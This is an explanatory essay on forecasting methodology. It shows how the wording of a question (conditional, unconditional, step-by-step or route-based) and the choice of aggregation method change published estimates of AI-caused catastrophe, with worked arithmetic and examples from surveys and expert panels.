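# How conditional, unconditional and step-by-step questions change estimates of AI catastrophe

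## What each kind of question asks

In published estimates, researchers, forecasters and company executives put the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe anywhere from below 0.01% to above 99%. Each figure is an elicited probability, a number someone gives when asked how likely an event is, and there is no long record of similar events to check it against. Much of the spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because the questions name different events and tell respondents to assume different things.

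In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world population below 5,000, by 2100. In a similar question in a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. AGI there meant, roughly, AI systems cheap and able enough to substitute fully for human labour. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the answers of people who took part in both. Among 78 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments, the median was 0.225% on the first question and 1% on the second. Among the AI experts, the medians were 2% and 6%.

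The unconditional and conditional questions should get different answers. Anyone answering the unconditional question has to allow for futures in which nobody builds AGI by 2070, and most people see less danger from AI in those futures. The conditional question excludes them by assuming that somebody builds AGI by then. A forecaster can give a different number for each without contradiction, just as a doctor can give a patient a low chance of dying this year and a higher chance if a tumour turns out to be malignant.

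This pair also differs in ways unrelated to AGI. Hadshar notes that the definitions of extinction were slightly different, and the later question did not name AI as the cause. ChatGPT was released during the survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

### The event and the form

In these studies a catastrophe usually means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as a share of the people alive at the start of the period. Extinction in the XPT meant a population under 5,000. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which could include a future where people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. The choice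 of event changes estimates a good deal, even in unconditional questions. The median forecasts of all 88 superforecasters in the XPT were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction from AI by the same date.

Once the event is fixed, a question about it can take four forms.

An *unconditional* question asks for the chance that the event happens by a date, without assuming anything about what happens first. In practice, such questions often have minor exceptions. For example, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, "barring" a catastrophe before sufficiently advanced AI existed.

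A *conditional* question asks for the chance of the event assuming that something else has happened. In questions about AI, the assumption is typically that AI has reached a capability milestone, a defined level of ability. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy based an essay contest partly on one such question: given that someone develops AGI by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe through loss of control over an AGI system? Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

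A *chain* breaks the event into successive steps. The respondent estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones occurred, then multiplies the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) used a chain of six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

In a *list of routes*, respondents put a number on each of several separate ways the event could come about. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gave researchers five scenarios and a catch-all, and asked how likely each was, assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already occurred. The answers are therefore shares of the total risk. Someone who gives one scenario a 30% share and puts the total risk at 10% is giving that scenario a 3% probability.

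Public debate tends to use "p(doom)", short for probability of doom, for all of these questions. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the term's possible meanings, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that, if AGI arrives, everyone dies shortly afterward. One person could give very different estimates for each.

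### The arithmetic that connects them

Write X for the catastrophe and M for the milestone, and read the upright bar in P(X | M) as "given". The law of total probability connects the conditional form with the unconditional one:

P(X) = P(M) × P(X | M) + P(not M) × P(X | not M)

The overall chance of catastrophe is the average of its chance if the milestone arrives and its chance if it does not, each weighted by how likely that case is. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 40% chance, catastrophe a 20% chance if the milestone arrives, and catastrophe a 1% chance if it does not. The overall chance is then (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.60 × 0.01), which is 8% + 0.6%, or 8.6%. With the same beliefs, the forecaster would answer 20% to the conditional question and 8.6% to the unconditional one.

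The unconditional answer is a weighted average of the two conditional answers, so it must lie between them. For this forecaster, an unconditional answer above 20% or below 1% would be inconsistent. This check works even if nobody asked how likely the milestone is.

The same formula turns published conditional figures into unconditional ones. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, conditional on AGI by 2070. It separately gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those two estimates gives about 39% by 2070. The formula's second term is zero because loss of control of AGI can't happen without AGI, so the unconditional estimate is 39% of 15%, or 5.8%, the figure Hadshar compares with the XPT forecasts. Comparing the raw 15% with the superforecasters' unconditional numbers would overstate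 the disagreement by a factor of more than two.

An unconditional estimate can also be converted into a conditional one. Samotsvety put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 81%. If takeover requires transformative AI, Samotsvety's 25% estimate for takeover becomes 25/81, or about 31%, conditional on transformative AI being developed.

Some well-known estimates cannot be converted this way because the speaker has not supplied the parts. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He does not make clear whether he is assuming that such AI will be developed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate alongside one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation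 or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate may be the more pessimistic one, but the higher number does not establish that. Someone who agreed with his 70%, saw a 50% chance of no regulation or slowdown, and put the risk at 20% otherwise would have an overall estimate of 45%.

Chains rest on the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The probability that three steps all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance overall but an 80% chance if A happens, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Someone who forgets to assume A when estimating B will get 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that long chains of steps give falsely low totals, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, partly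 because people make this mistake.

Even a correct step-by-step estimate gives only the probability of catastrophe by the path it describes. Carlsmith says that his argument covers one version of the worry about AI and that there are others. If catastrophe could happen another way, the product of the step probabilities is a lower bound on the total probability.

The probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe add instead of multiplying if no two routes can both happen. If two can, the sum counts the overlap twice. For example, two routes with probabilities of 4% and 3%, and a 1% chance that both occur, give a total of 4% + 3% − 1% = 6%.

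### Testing one person's answers

These questions can be used together to test whether a person's estimates are consistent. The person gives the chance of the milestone, the chance of catastrophe with it and without it, and the chance of catastrophe overall. Multiplying each conditional estimate by the chance of its condition and adding the two results gives the implied total, which should match the overall estimate the person gave directly. Coherence means that a person's stated probabilities agree with the laws of probability in this way.

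Suppose the forecaster from the invented case says 3% when asked directly, while the other three answers imply 8.6%. The 3% would be consistent with them if the milestone had about a 10.5% chance instead of 40%, or if the conditional risk were much lower than 20%. The four numbers are therefore inconsistent, but the test can't identify which of them is wrong.

Psychologists use many similar checks. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how experimenters ask for related judgments independently, then combine them into expressions that should equal zero if the judgments are consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies the law of total probability to language models by comparing a model's direct answer with the average of its conditional ones.

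Asking the questions separately matters. One forecaster who already put existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% divided the future into five periods in which AGI might arrive. He put the risk at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025, falling to 45% if it arrived after 2060. Weighted by the chance of AGI arriving in each period, his estimates averaged 50.45%. They are consistent with his overall estimate, but he had that estimate in mind when he made them.

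Coherence is also easy to achieve, and coherent answers can be badly wrong about the world. A person who says 50% to everything passes this check, since half of 50% plus half of 50% is 50%. The same person fails other checks. For example, the chance of rain should equal the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without wind, but this person gives 50% for the first and a total of 100% for the other two.

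Two questions can produce different numbers for several reasons. The law of total probability may require the difference, as it does for the gap between 20% and 8.6%. The answers may be incoherent, with a gap larger or smaller than is consistent with how likely the person thinks the milestone is. Or the wording or format may change the answers even though the event and the assumptions stay the same. This is called a framing effect, and the laws of probability don't justify it. It would occur, for instance, if people gave probabilities for extinction and survival that did not add up to 100%.

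### Why group medians can fail when every member passes

Most studies report medians, and these rules do not hold for medians. They can fail even when three people each estimate the chance of a milestone and the chance of catastrophe given that milestone, and all three agree that catastrophe cannot happen without it.

| | Milestone | Catastrophe given milestone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
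| Second person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third person | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Each person's answers here are coherent, yet the product of the two medians is 0.25, while the median of the three products is 0.09. The people who think the milestone is more likely also think it is less dangerous, and taking the median of each column separately loses that pattern.

Means work somewhat better. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* treats the plain average as sound when all judges are coherent and forecast the same set of events. In the table, the mean chance of the milestone is 0.5 and the mean total is about 0.143, which implies a conditional risk of 29%. But the mean of the three conditional answers is 50%, so multiplying the column means again gives 0.25 rather than 0.143. The paper also shows that averaging fails when judges are incoherent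 or answer different questions, and human panels usually have both problems to some degree.

The choice of average can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates estimated a risk of about 1.6% using an average that gives high answers less influence. The arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.65%.

The XPT figures are an example of this difficulty. A person who answered 0.225% and 1% would be coherent only if they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. Superforecasters in the tournament also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their medians were 21% by 2050 and 74.9% by 2100, which suggests a figure well above 22.5% for 2070. The medians therefore seem to fail the test, but this doesn't show that the forecasters were incoherent. Only 26 to 31 of them answered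 the question about Bostrom, his affirmation is a different milestone from the one in the survey, and medians can fail the test even when each forecaster is coherent.

It is better to do the arithmetic for each person first and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 to estimate how much of this century's total catastrophic risk experts attribute to AI. It calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk and reported the median, which was 67% under rapid AI progress. Dividing the median AI risk of 10% by the median total risk of 15% happens to give the same answer.

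### The same people, or separate groups

Researchers can compare two questions by asking the same people both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* did this with 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that risk would change if language models reached various capabilities. Only this within-person design allows the coherence test, which needs all the answers to come from the same person. Its weakness is that respondents can see how the questions are related. Some will adjust the second number to fit the first, and others may raise it because they assume a question about dangerous capabilities should get a higher answer.

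The alternative is to assign people at random to groups and give each group one version of the question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling noise comes from the wording. The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers used several differently framed questions about extinction in this way. This design can show how much wording changes answers on average, but not that any individual's estimates are incoherent.

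The gap between two groups' answers is also hard to interpret when one group gets a conditional question and the other an unconditional one, because it combines the difference that arithmetic requires with any effect of framing. Asking a third group for the chance of the milestone does not fully solve this, because multiplying group averages can give a different result from averaging the individual totals (0.25 versus 0.143 in the table). The comparison is cleanest when both versions of the question describe the same event under the same assumptions.

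Comparisons between unrelated samples are weaker than either design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused a question from the 2023 survey about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, this time with the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5% and its median fell in the 40–60% band, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among the AI researchers. The paper lists as likely reasons for the gap that the audience had chosen to attend, that the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and replaced free answers with bands, and that AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Its data cannot separate the effects of these differences.

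## What it takes to suppose that a milestone has been reached

The arithmetic that links conditional and unconditional estimates works even if the conditional estimate is bad. To give a good one, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which somebody has reached the milestone, then judge how dangerous that world is. Philosophers call this procedure the Ramsey test, after Frank Ramsey. A person adds the supposition to their existing beliefs, changes those beliefs only as much as they must to keep them consistent with it, and then judges how likely the event is.

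Supposing that an AI milestone has been reached requires large changes to other beliefs. If somebody builds AGI by 2030, progress was fast, and the last stretch may have been faster still. The developers probably used something close to today's training methods, since they had little time to invent others. Safety researchers had only a few years to prepare, and no government or treaty stopped the work. The short preparation time raises the estimated risk, while the familiar methods lower it by making it more likely that today's safety research applies. A forecaster who ignores these changes and imagines AGI in an otherwise unchanged present is answering a different question.

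The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, can carry out this procedure literally with a computer model that simulates paths of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept only the paths in which AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. On those paths, the median date was February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On most of them, AI also had better research judgement by September 2026 than the group's simpler extrapolation assumed. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later, because paths that met both conditions were accelerating more slowly than was typical of paths that met the first.

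Supposing that a milestone has been reached means considering the whole histories in which it is reached, including whatever else is typical of them. This standard still applies even though nobody can run thousands of simulated histories in their head.

### Why the date is part of the condition

"AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2100" are different conditions, even when the catastrophe is the same. AGI in 2029 would satisfy both, but AGI that took another half-century would satisfy only the second. A conditional estimate for 2100 is therefore an average over arrival dates, weighted by how likely each date is.

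Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, which leaves 60% for the years between. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AGI comes by 2030 and 10% if it comes after that. Her risk given AGI by 2100 is then

(0.20 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10) / 0.80 = 15%

The later date alone halves her answer.

Many people think an early arrival is worse, including the forecaster who split AGI's possible arrival into five periods and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and that "we need more time". His judgement of the risk depends on the year, so his answer to a question that leaves the year open would mix his judgements about different years.

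If the question asks about catastrophe by 2100, a later AGI arrival also leaves less time for it to happen: seventy years if AGI arrives in 2030, but five if it arrives in 2095. A forecaster who thought both arrivals equally dangerous in the long run should still give a lower probability for the later one. Asking about catastrophe within a fixed period after the milestone avoids this problem.

### Milestones as evidence and as causes

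A storm is likely given a low barometer reading, but holding the needle up would not prevent the storm, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Some AI milestones may be partly like that reading. Reaching one early would be a sign that companies are racing, and a race could cause harm in ways that have little to do with the milestone.

Take as the milestone a set score on a test of research skill by 2030. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a hard race between developers, and holds these beliefs about each case:

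| | Chance of the milestone | Risk with the milestone | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| No race | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The milestone has a 50% chance of happening. Of the futures where it happens, 80% involve a race, so the conditional risk is (0.80 × 30%) + (0.20 × 10%), or 26%. Of the futures where it doesn't, only 20% involve a race, and the risk is 8%. The overall risk is 17%.

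If a law blocked the milestone but left the race alone, the risk would be 12.5%, not the 8% estimated for futures without the milestone. The race would be as likely as before, so the risk would be the plain average of 20% and 5%. The 8% was low mostly because futures without the milestone tended to be futures without a race. Even if the milestone did no harm at all, with the risk at 30% in a race and 5% otherwise whatever the test score, the conditional estimates would still differ, at 25% with the milestone and 10% without it, though a ban would not change the risk.

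Supposing that a milestone has been reached can mean two different operations, which are easy to confuse. Conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory, discards every future without the milestone and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which raises the share of race futures from 50% to 80%. The philosopher David Lewis described an alternative called imaging, which keeps every future and changes each one just enough for the milestone to occur. The share of race futures then stays at 50%, and the risk with the milestone is 20% instead of 26%. Conditioning treats the milestone as evidence about what kind of world this is, while imaging is closer to treating it as a cause.

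The law of total probability requires the evidential answers. A respondent who gives the causal ones, 20% and 12.5%, gets an implied total of 16.25% instead of 17%. This error is small, but it could be larger if the race and the milestone were more strongly linked. Someone deciding whether to support a ban needs the causal answer, which a survey doesn't collect if it asks only for the chance of catastrophe "given" the milestone.

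How much the barometer problem matters depends on the milestone. If the catastrophe is loss of control over AGI, it cannot happen without AGI, so preventing AGI until some date also prevents the catastrophe until then. The problem is worse for test scores and other markers of progress, and for broad outcomes such as human extinction that could happen in other ways. The third factor can also make the conditional estimate understate the harm the milestone itself causes, as it would if well-run, well-funded laboratories both reach the milestone sooner and handle what they build better.

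### How people judge conditionals in experiments

Psychologists have studied how people handle suppositions, mostly with simple frequencies, coloured shapes and unconnected future events. The experiments described here did not ask about AI catastrophe, so we can only infer that their results apply to such questions. That inference is probably weaker for practised forecasters than for students and members of the public, who were the participants.

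People who suppose that something is true risk coming to believe it. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining how it might be, or imagining that it was. He argued that people do these tasks by temporarily treating the hypothesis as true and checking how well it fits the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they weigh the evidence, and it leads them to neglect the alternatives. He concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

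In a conditional question about AI, this could happen twice. A respondent who supposes that AGI has arrived, and then works out how it might lead to disaster, should give a higher conditional estimate. The same respondent may also come to think AGI itself more likely, which would raise the implied total if the question about the milestone comes second. Asking for the chance of the milestone first would avoid this second effect. Supposition need not make respondents more pessimistic, since someone who spends ten minutes explaining how AGI could arrive safely should give a lower conditional estimate.

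A second problem pulls answers down. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, gave people the frequencies of four kinds of case (p with q, p without q, q without p, and neither) and asked how probable the statement "if p then q" was. They compared three readings. With a milestone at 40% and a conditional risk of 20%, the readings of "if AGI arrives, there will be a catastrophe" give very different numbers:

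- The conditional probability is 20%.
- The probability of both events is 0.40 × 0.20, or 8%.
- The third reading comes from textbook logic, where the statement is false only if AGI arrives and no catastrophe follows. That makes it 68% probable, mostly because AGI may never arrive.

Three experiments ruled out the logic-textbook reading. Half of the participants answered with the conditional probability, and most of the rest gave the probability that both events happen. *Thinking about conditionals*, a follow-up study of 120 participants by Evans, Handley and colleagues, starts from the finding that these are two distinct groups of people, so the second answer is unlikely to be just an occasional slip.

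A respondent of the second kind would say 8% where the question called for 20%. The less likely the milestone, the larger the error, and an analyst who didn't notice would make it worse. Multiplying the 8% by the 40% chance of the milestone, as the formula requires, discounts for the milestone twice and gives 3.2%. (In a long chain the more familiar worry is the opposite habit, where people forget to assume the earlier steps at all.)

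This error may be rarer in AI surveys, because the frequencies in those experiments came with no story connecting p with q, whereas AGI is supposed to cause the catastrophe. In *The probability of causal conditionals*, Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues ran three experiments on causal statements like this and found support for the conditional-probability reading. They found the same for the matching counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. These results are reassuring about the error, but less so about the confusion between evidence and cause. They suggest that changing "if AGI arrives" to "if AGI were to arrive" may not be enough to switch respondents from an evidential reading to a causal one.

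Wording probably helps as well. Surveys can ask for the probability of catastrophe "assuming that" AGI has arrived, rather than the probability of an "if" sentence. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) used that phrase in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, and their participants handled it well. Forty-five Princeton students saw sets of 20 coloured shapes, flashed too briefly to count. For each set they estimated, at different moments, the chance that a random shape was, say, red, the chance that it was a red square, and the chance that it was square assuming it was red. Their estimates of this last chance averaged 0.35 when the true value was 0.33, and 0.63 when it was 0.67.

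The experiment was mainly designed to test whether people reach such answers by the textbook definition, dividing the chance of both events by the chance of the condition. Apparently they don't. When the experimenters did the division using each student's own numbers, the averages were 0.70 and 0.93 for those same two levels, and 1.03 for the highest level, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Students tended to overestimate the chance of both events and, at the higher levels, to underestimate the chance of the condition. In a second experiment, with 45 other students, the division worked better when the denominator was the sum of the estimates for the condition's two parts (red squares and red shapes that weren't square), because people gave the parts more probability than the whole.

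The third experiment is the closest to forecasting. Zhao and colleagues recruited 557 members of the public online and asked about twelve pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each person saw only one version of each pair. The average answers were:

| What people estimated | Average |
|---|---|
| The condition | 0.46 |
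| Both events | 0.43 |
| The event, assuming the condition | 0.45 |
| The same, by dividing both events by the condition | 0.91 |
| The same, with the condition's two parts summed | 0.50 |

If the condition has a probability of 0.46 and the event has a probability of 0.45 given the condition, the probability of both should be about 0.21, but people estimated 0.43. The table can't prove that the direct conditional answers were more accurate, because there is no true answer to check them against and the figures are averages over different people. In the experiments with shapes, the direct conditional answers usually were more accurate.

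For AI, this mostly affects conditional probabilities that analysts derive by division, such as the 31% risk of takeover given transformative AI that follows from Samotsvety's forecasts. If forecasters overstate the probability of combined events as the public did, the derived figure will be higher than the one they would give if asked to assume transformative AI. It seems safer to ask forecasters for the conditional probability directly when that is the number that matters.

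Zhao and colleagues suggest, though they have not tested it, that people making a conditional judgement may picture a few salient ways the condition could come true, judge how likely the event is in each, and average the results, rather than divide one probability by another. Often only one scenario might come to mind. If that is right, two people who hear "assume AGI by 2040" may be judging quite different worlds, one a secret military project and the other a slow commercial rollout. They could then give very different estimates even if they agree on how dangerous each world would be.

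### What happens as the milestone gets closer

Go back to the forecaster who put the risk at 20% with the milestone and 1% without it. For her the formula reduces to

P(X) = 1% + 19% × P(M)

and the overall estimate climbs towards the conditional one as the milestone becomes more likely.

| Chance of the milestone | Overall risk | Gap below the conditional 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 17.1 points |
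| 40% | 8.6% | 11.4 points |
| 70% | 14.3% | 5.7 points |
| 90% | 18.1% | 1.9 points |
| 100% | 20% | none |

Her overall estimate more than doubles between the second row and the fourth, from 8.6% to 18.1%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous the technology would be. Someone who tracked only the overall estimate would think she had. Once AI has reached a milestone, as it did with one in virology, the condition is a fact, and the conditional and unconditional questions should get the same answer.

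She can also use the table to catch a mistake. Suppose she raises the probability of the milestone from 40% to 90% but leaves her overall estimate at 8.6%, perhaps because it is the figure she always gives. If she still thinks the risk without the milestone is 1%, she has in effect cut her conditional estimate from 20% to about 9.4%. She may have good reasons for the lower figure, but she should be aware that she has changed it.

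### Whether shorter timelines should change the conditional estimate

In November 2026 several forecasters made a jump of this kind. METR, which measures AI systems' capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

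In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, then gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In the invented forecaster's formula, those two figures give overall risks of 7.65% and 13.35%, so colleagues' disagreement about the milestone alone could raise the total by about three quarters.

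People who shorten their timelines can keep their conditional estimates of catastrophe if the new evidence bears on catastrophe only through the milestone. Under that condition, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out, they can change the probability of the milestone, leave the estimates of catastrophe with and without it as they were, and recompute the total.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes in effect the same argument about a different pair of events. He says METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research and does not show whether automated research would then lead quickly to AI that outdoes experts in all other fields. People with long timelines have usually doubted this second step, for example because data from outside AI research is slow to collect. He thinks they should raise their estimate of the chance of automated AI research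 but keep their estimate of what would follow from it. The AI Futures Project's model treats the second step as another milestone of AI research, so the same evidence brings both dates forward in the model. Tadepalli's argument seems right, but it leaves open how strong the bottleneck at the second step is.

Jeffrey's proviso is harder to satisfy for the chance of catastrophe. One difficulty is that the risk may depend on when AGI arrives. The forecaster who put the risk at 30% if AGI arrives by 2030 and 10% if it arrives later had an average of 15% for AGI by 2100. If she now gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and 90% by 2100, her average becomes (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.10) / 0.90, or about 23%. Her estimates for early and late arrival haven't changed, but she would be wrong to keep the average at 15% because early arrival now has more weight in it.

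The other difficulty is that news about the speed of AI progress is usually also evidence about its dangers. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. That is mainly evidence about when superintelligence might come. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems, which bears on how badly things would go if superintelligence came soon, since a rival could steal the technology and race ahead. Lifland and colleagues likewise write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. An acceleration driven by AI is itself some evidence that the final stretch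 would be fast, with less time to notice and correct problems.

Other considerations lower the conditional estimate. If AGI arrives within a year or two, it will probably resemble current systems, and people already know something about how those behave. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem pretty nice. They disagreed separately about timing. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Two people who agreed about timing could still disagree widely about the risk.

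Recomputing a total after such news also requires that the milestone estimate and the risk estimate rest on the same assumptions, and in public statements they often don't. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The one-third is conditional on no slowdown, while the 10% seems to allow for one, because he added that the risk would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. Dividing 10% by one-third gives a 30% risk of takeover given superintelligence, but if the possibility of a slowdown lowers the chance of superintelligence within the year to, say, a quarter, the result is 40%. Both calculations assume that takeover requires superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul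 Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up Christiano's position as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That figure is conditional on speed and has no date, so it can't replace either of the other two.

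## What expert panels say under different capability scenarios

Estimates like Christiano's are hard to combine because each one carries its own assumptions about what developers and governments will do. A survey can fix some of those assumptions by giving everyone the same written description of the world and asking how dangerous that world is. The Forecasting Research Institute did this between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel regularly questions AI scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. This time the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert answered:

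| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. None of these ratios is very exact, because most of the medians are round numbers, which people often choose when they are unsure. If the median for slow progress by 2100 had been 3% instead of 2%, the ratio would have been 3.3.

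Estimates of catastrophe were unusually sensitive to the scenario. By comparison, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, only about 50% more.

### What the two scenarios describe

Both scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the description the institute wrote for the panel's first wave in 2025, AI completes about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Household robots can unload a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional human help. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. It finishes years of research in days, weeks or months, no freelance programmer can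 outdo it, and a robot can fix the plumbing in a house it has never seen.

These scenarios describe what AI can do, and the 2025 text adds that regulation or social norms might prevent people from using it for everything it is capable of. Respondents must therefore decide for themselves whether anyone has put such systems in charge of anything important and whether safety research has kept up.

The slow scenario also doesn't rule out advanced AI later on. In the institute's previous wave, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outdoes nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happened, the median expert thought it equally likely to come before or after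 2050. Much of the 2% risk under slow progress therefore presumably comes from powerful AI that arrives after 2030, so the figure doesn't measure the risk in a world without AGI. The gap between 2% and 10% shows how much risk experts think a fast start adds. The difference in risk between a world with AGI and one that never builds it could well be larger.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The same panel thinks a far smaller AI-caused disaster is more likely than not by 2050.

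The experts seem to have thought that faster progress would raise the risk from AI but leave other risks about the same. Under rapid progress, they put the risk of catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, with 10% from AI and the other 5% from other causes. Under slow progress, they put the risk from AI at 2%, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of about 6.7%, with a little under 5% from other causes. This comparison is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

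### Who answered, and whether they saw both scenarios

LEAP began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's summary of the ninth wave doesn't give the number who answered or state whether each person saw both scenarios, though they probably did. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports LEAP panelists' earlier answers to questions about the economy. For the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of Americans in 2030, the unconditional forecast and the forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress each came from 231 LEAP experts. The institute is unlikely to have split the panel only for catastrophe.

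If each expert saw both scenarios, the gap doesn't come from one group happening to be more worried than the other. Some of it might still come from experts who thought the pace of progress made little difference but hesitated to give the same estimate twice.

### What the unconditional answer should be

The summary has no unconditional figure for AI catastrophe. The institute asked for unconditional forecasts on at least one other question in the wave, about how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian. It is still possible to estimate limits for the missing figure.

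Suppose that slow, moderate and rapid progress cover every possibility. A person's overall estimate is then a weighted average of three conditional ones, and must lie between the lowest and the highest. If every expert considers the slow world the safest and the rapid world the most dangerous, the median unconditional estimate should be:

- between 0.08% and 1% by 2030
- between 1% and 5% by 2050
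- between 2% and 10% by 2100

Most rules that link one person's answers don't hold for medians, but this one does, provided the same people answer every question. If everybody's overall estimate is at least as high as their own estimate for slow progress, the median overall estimate can't be lower than the median for slow progress. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit.

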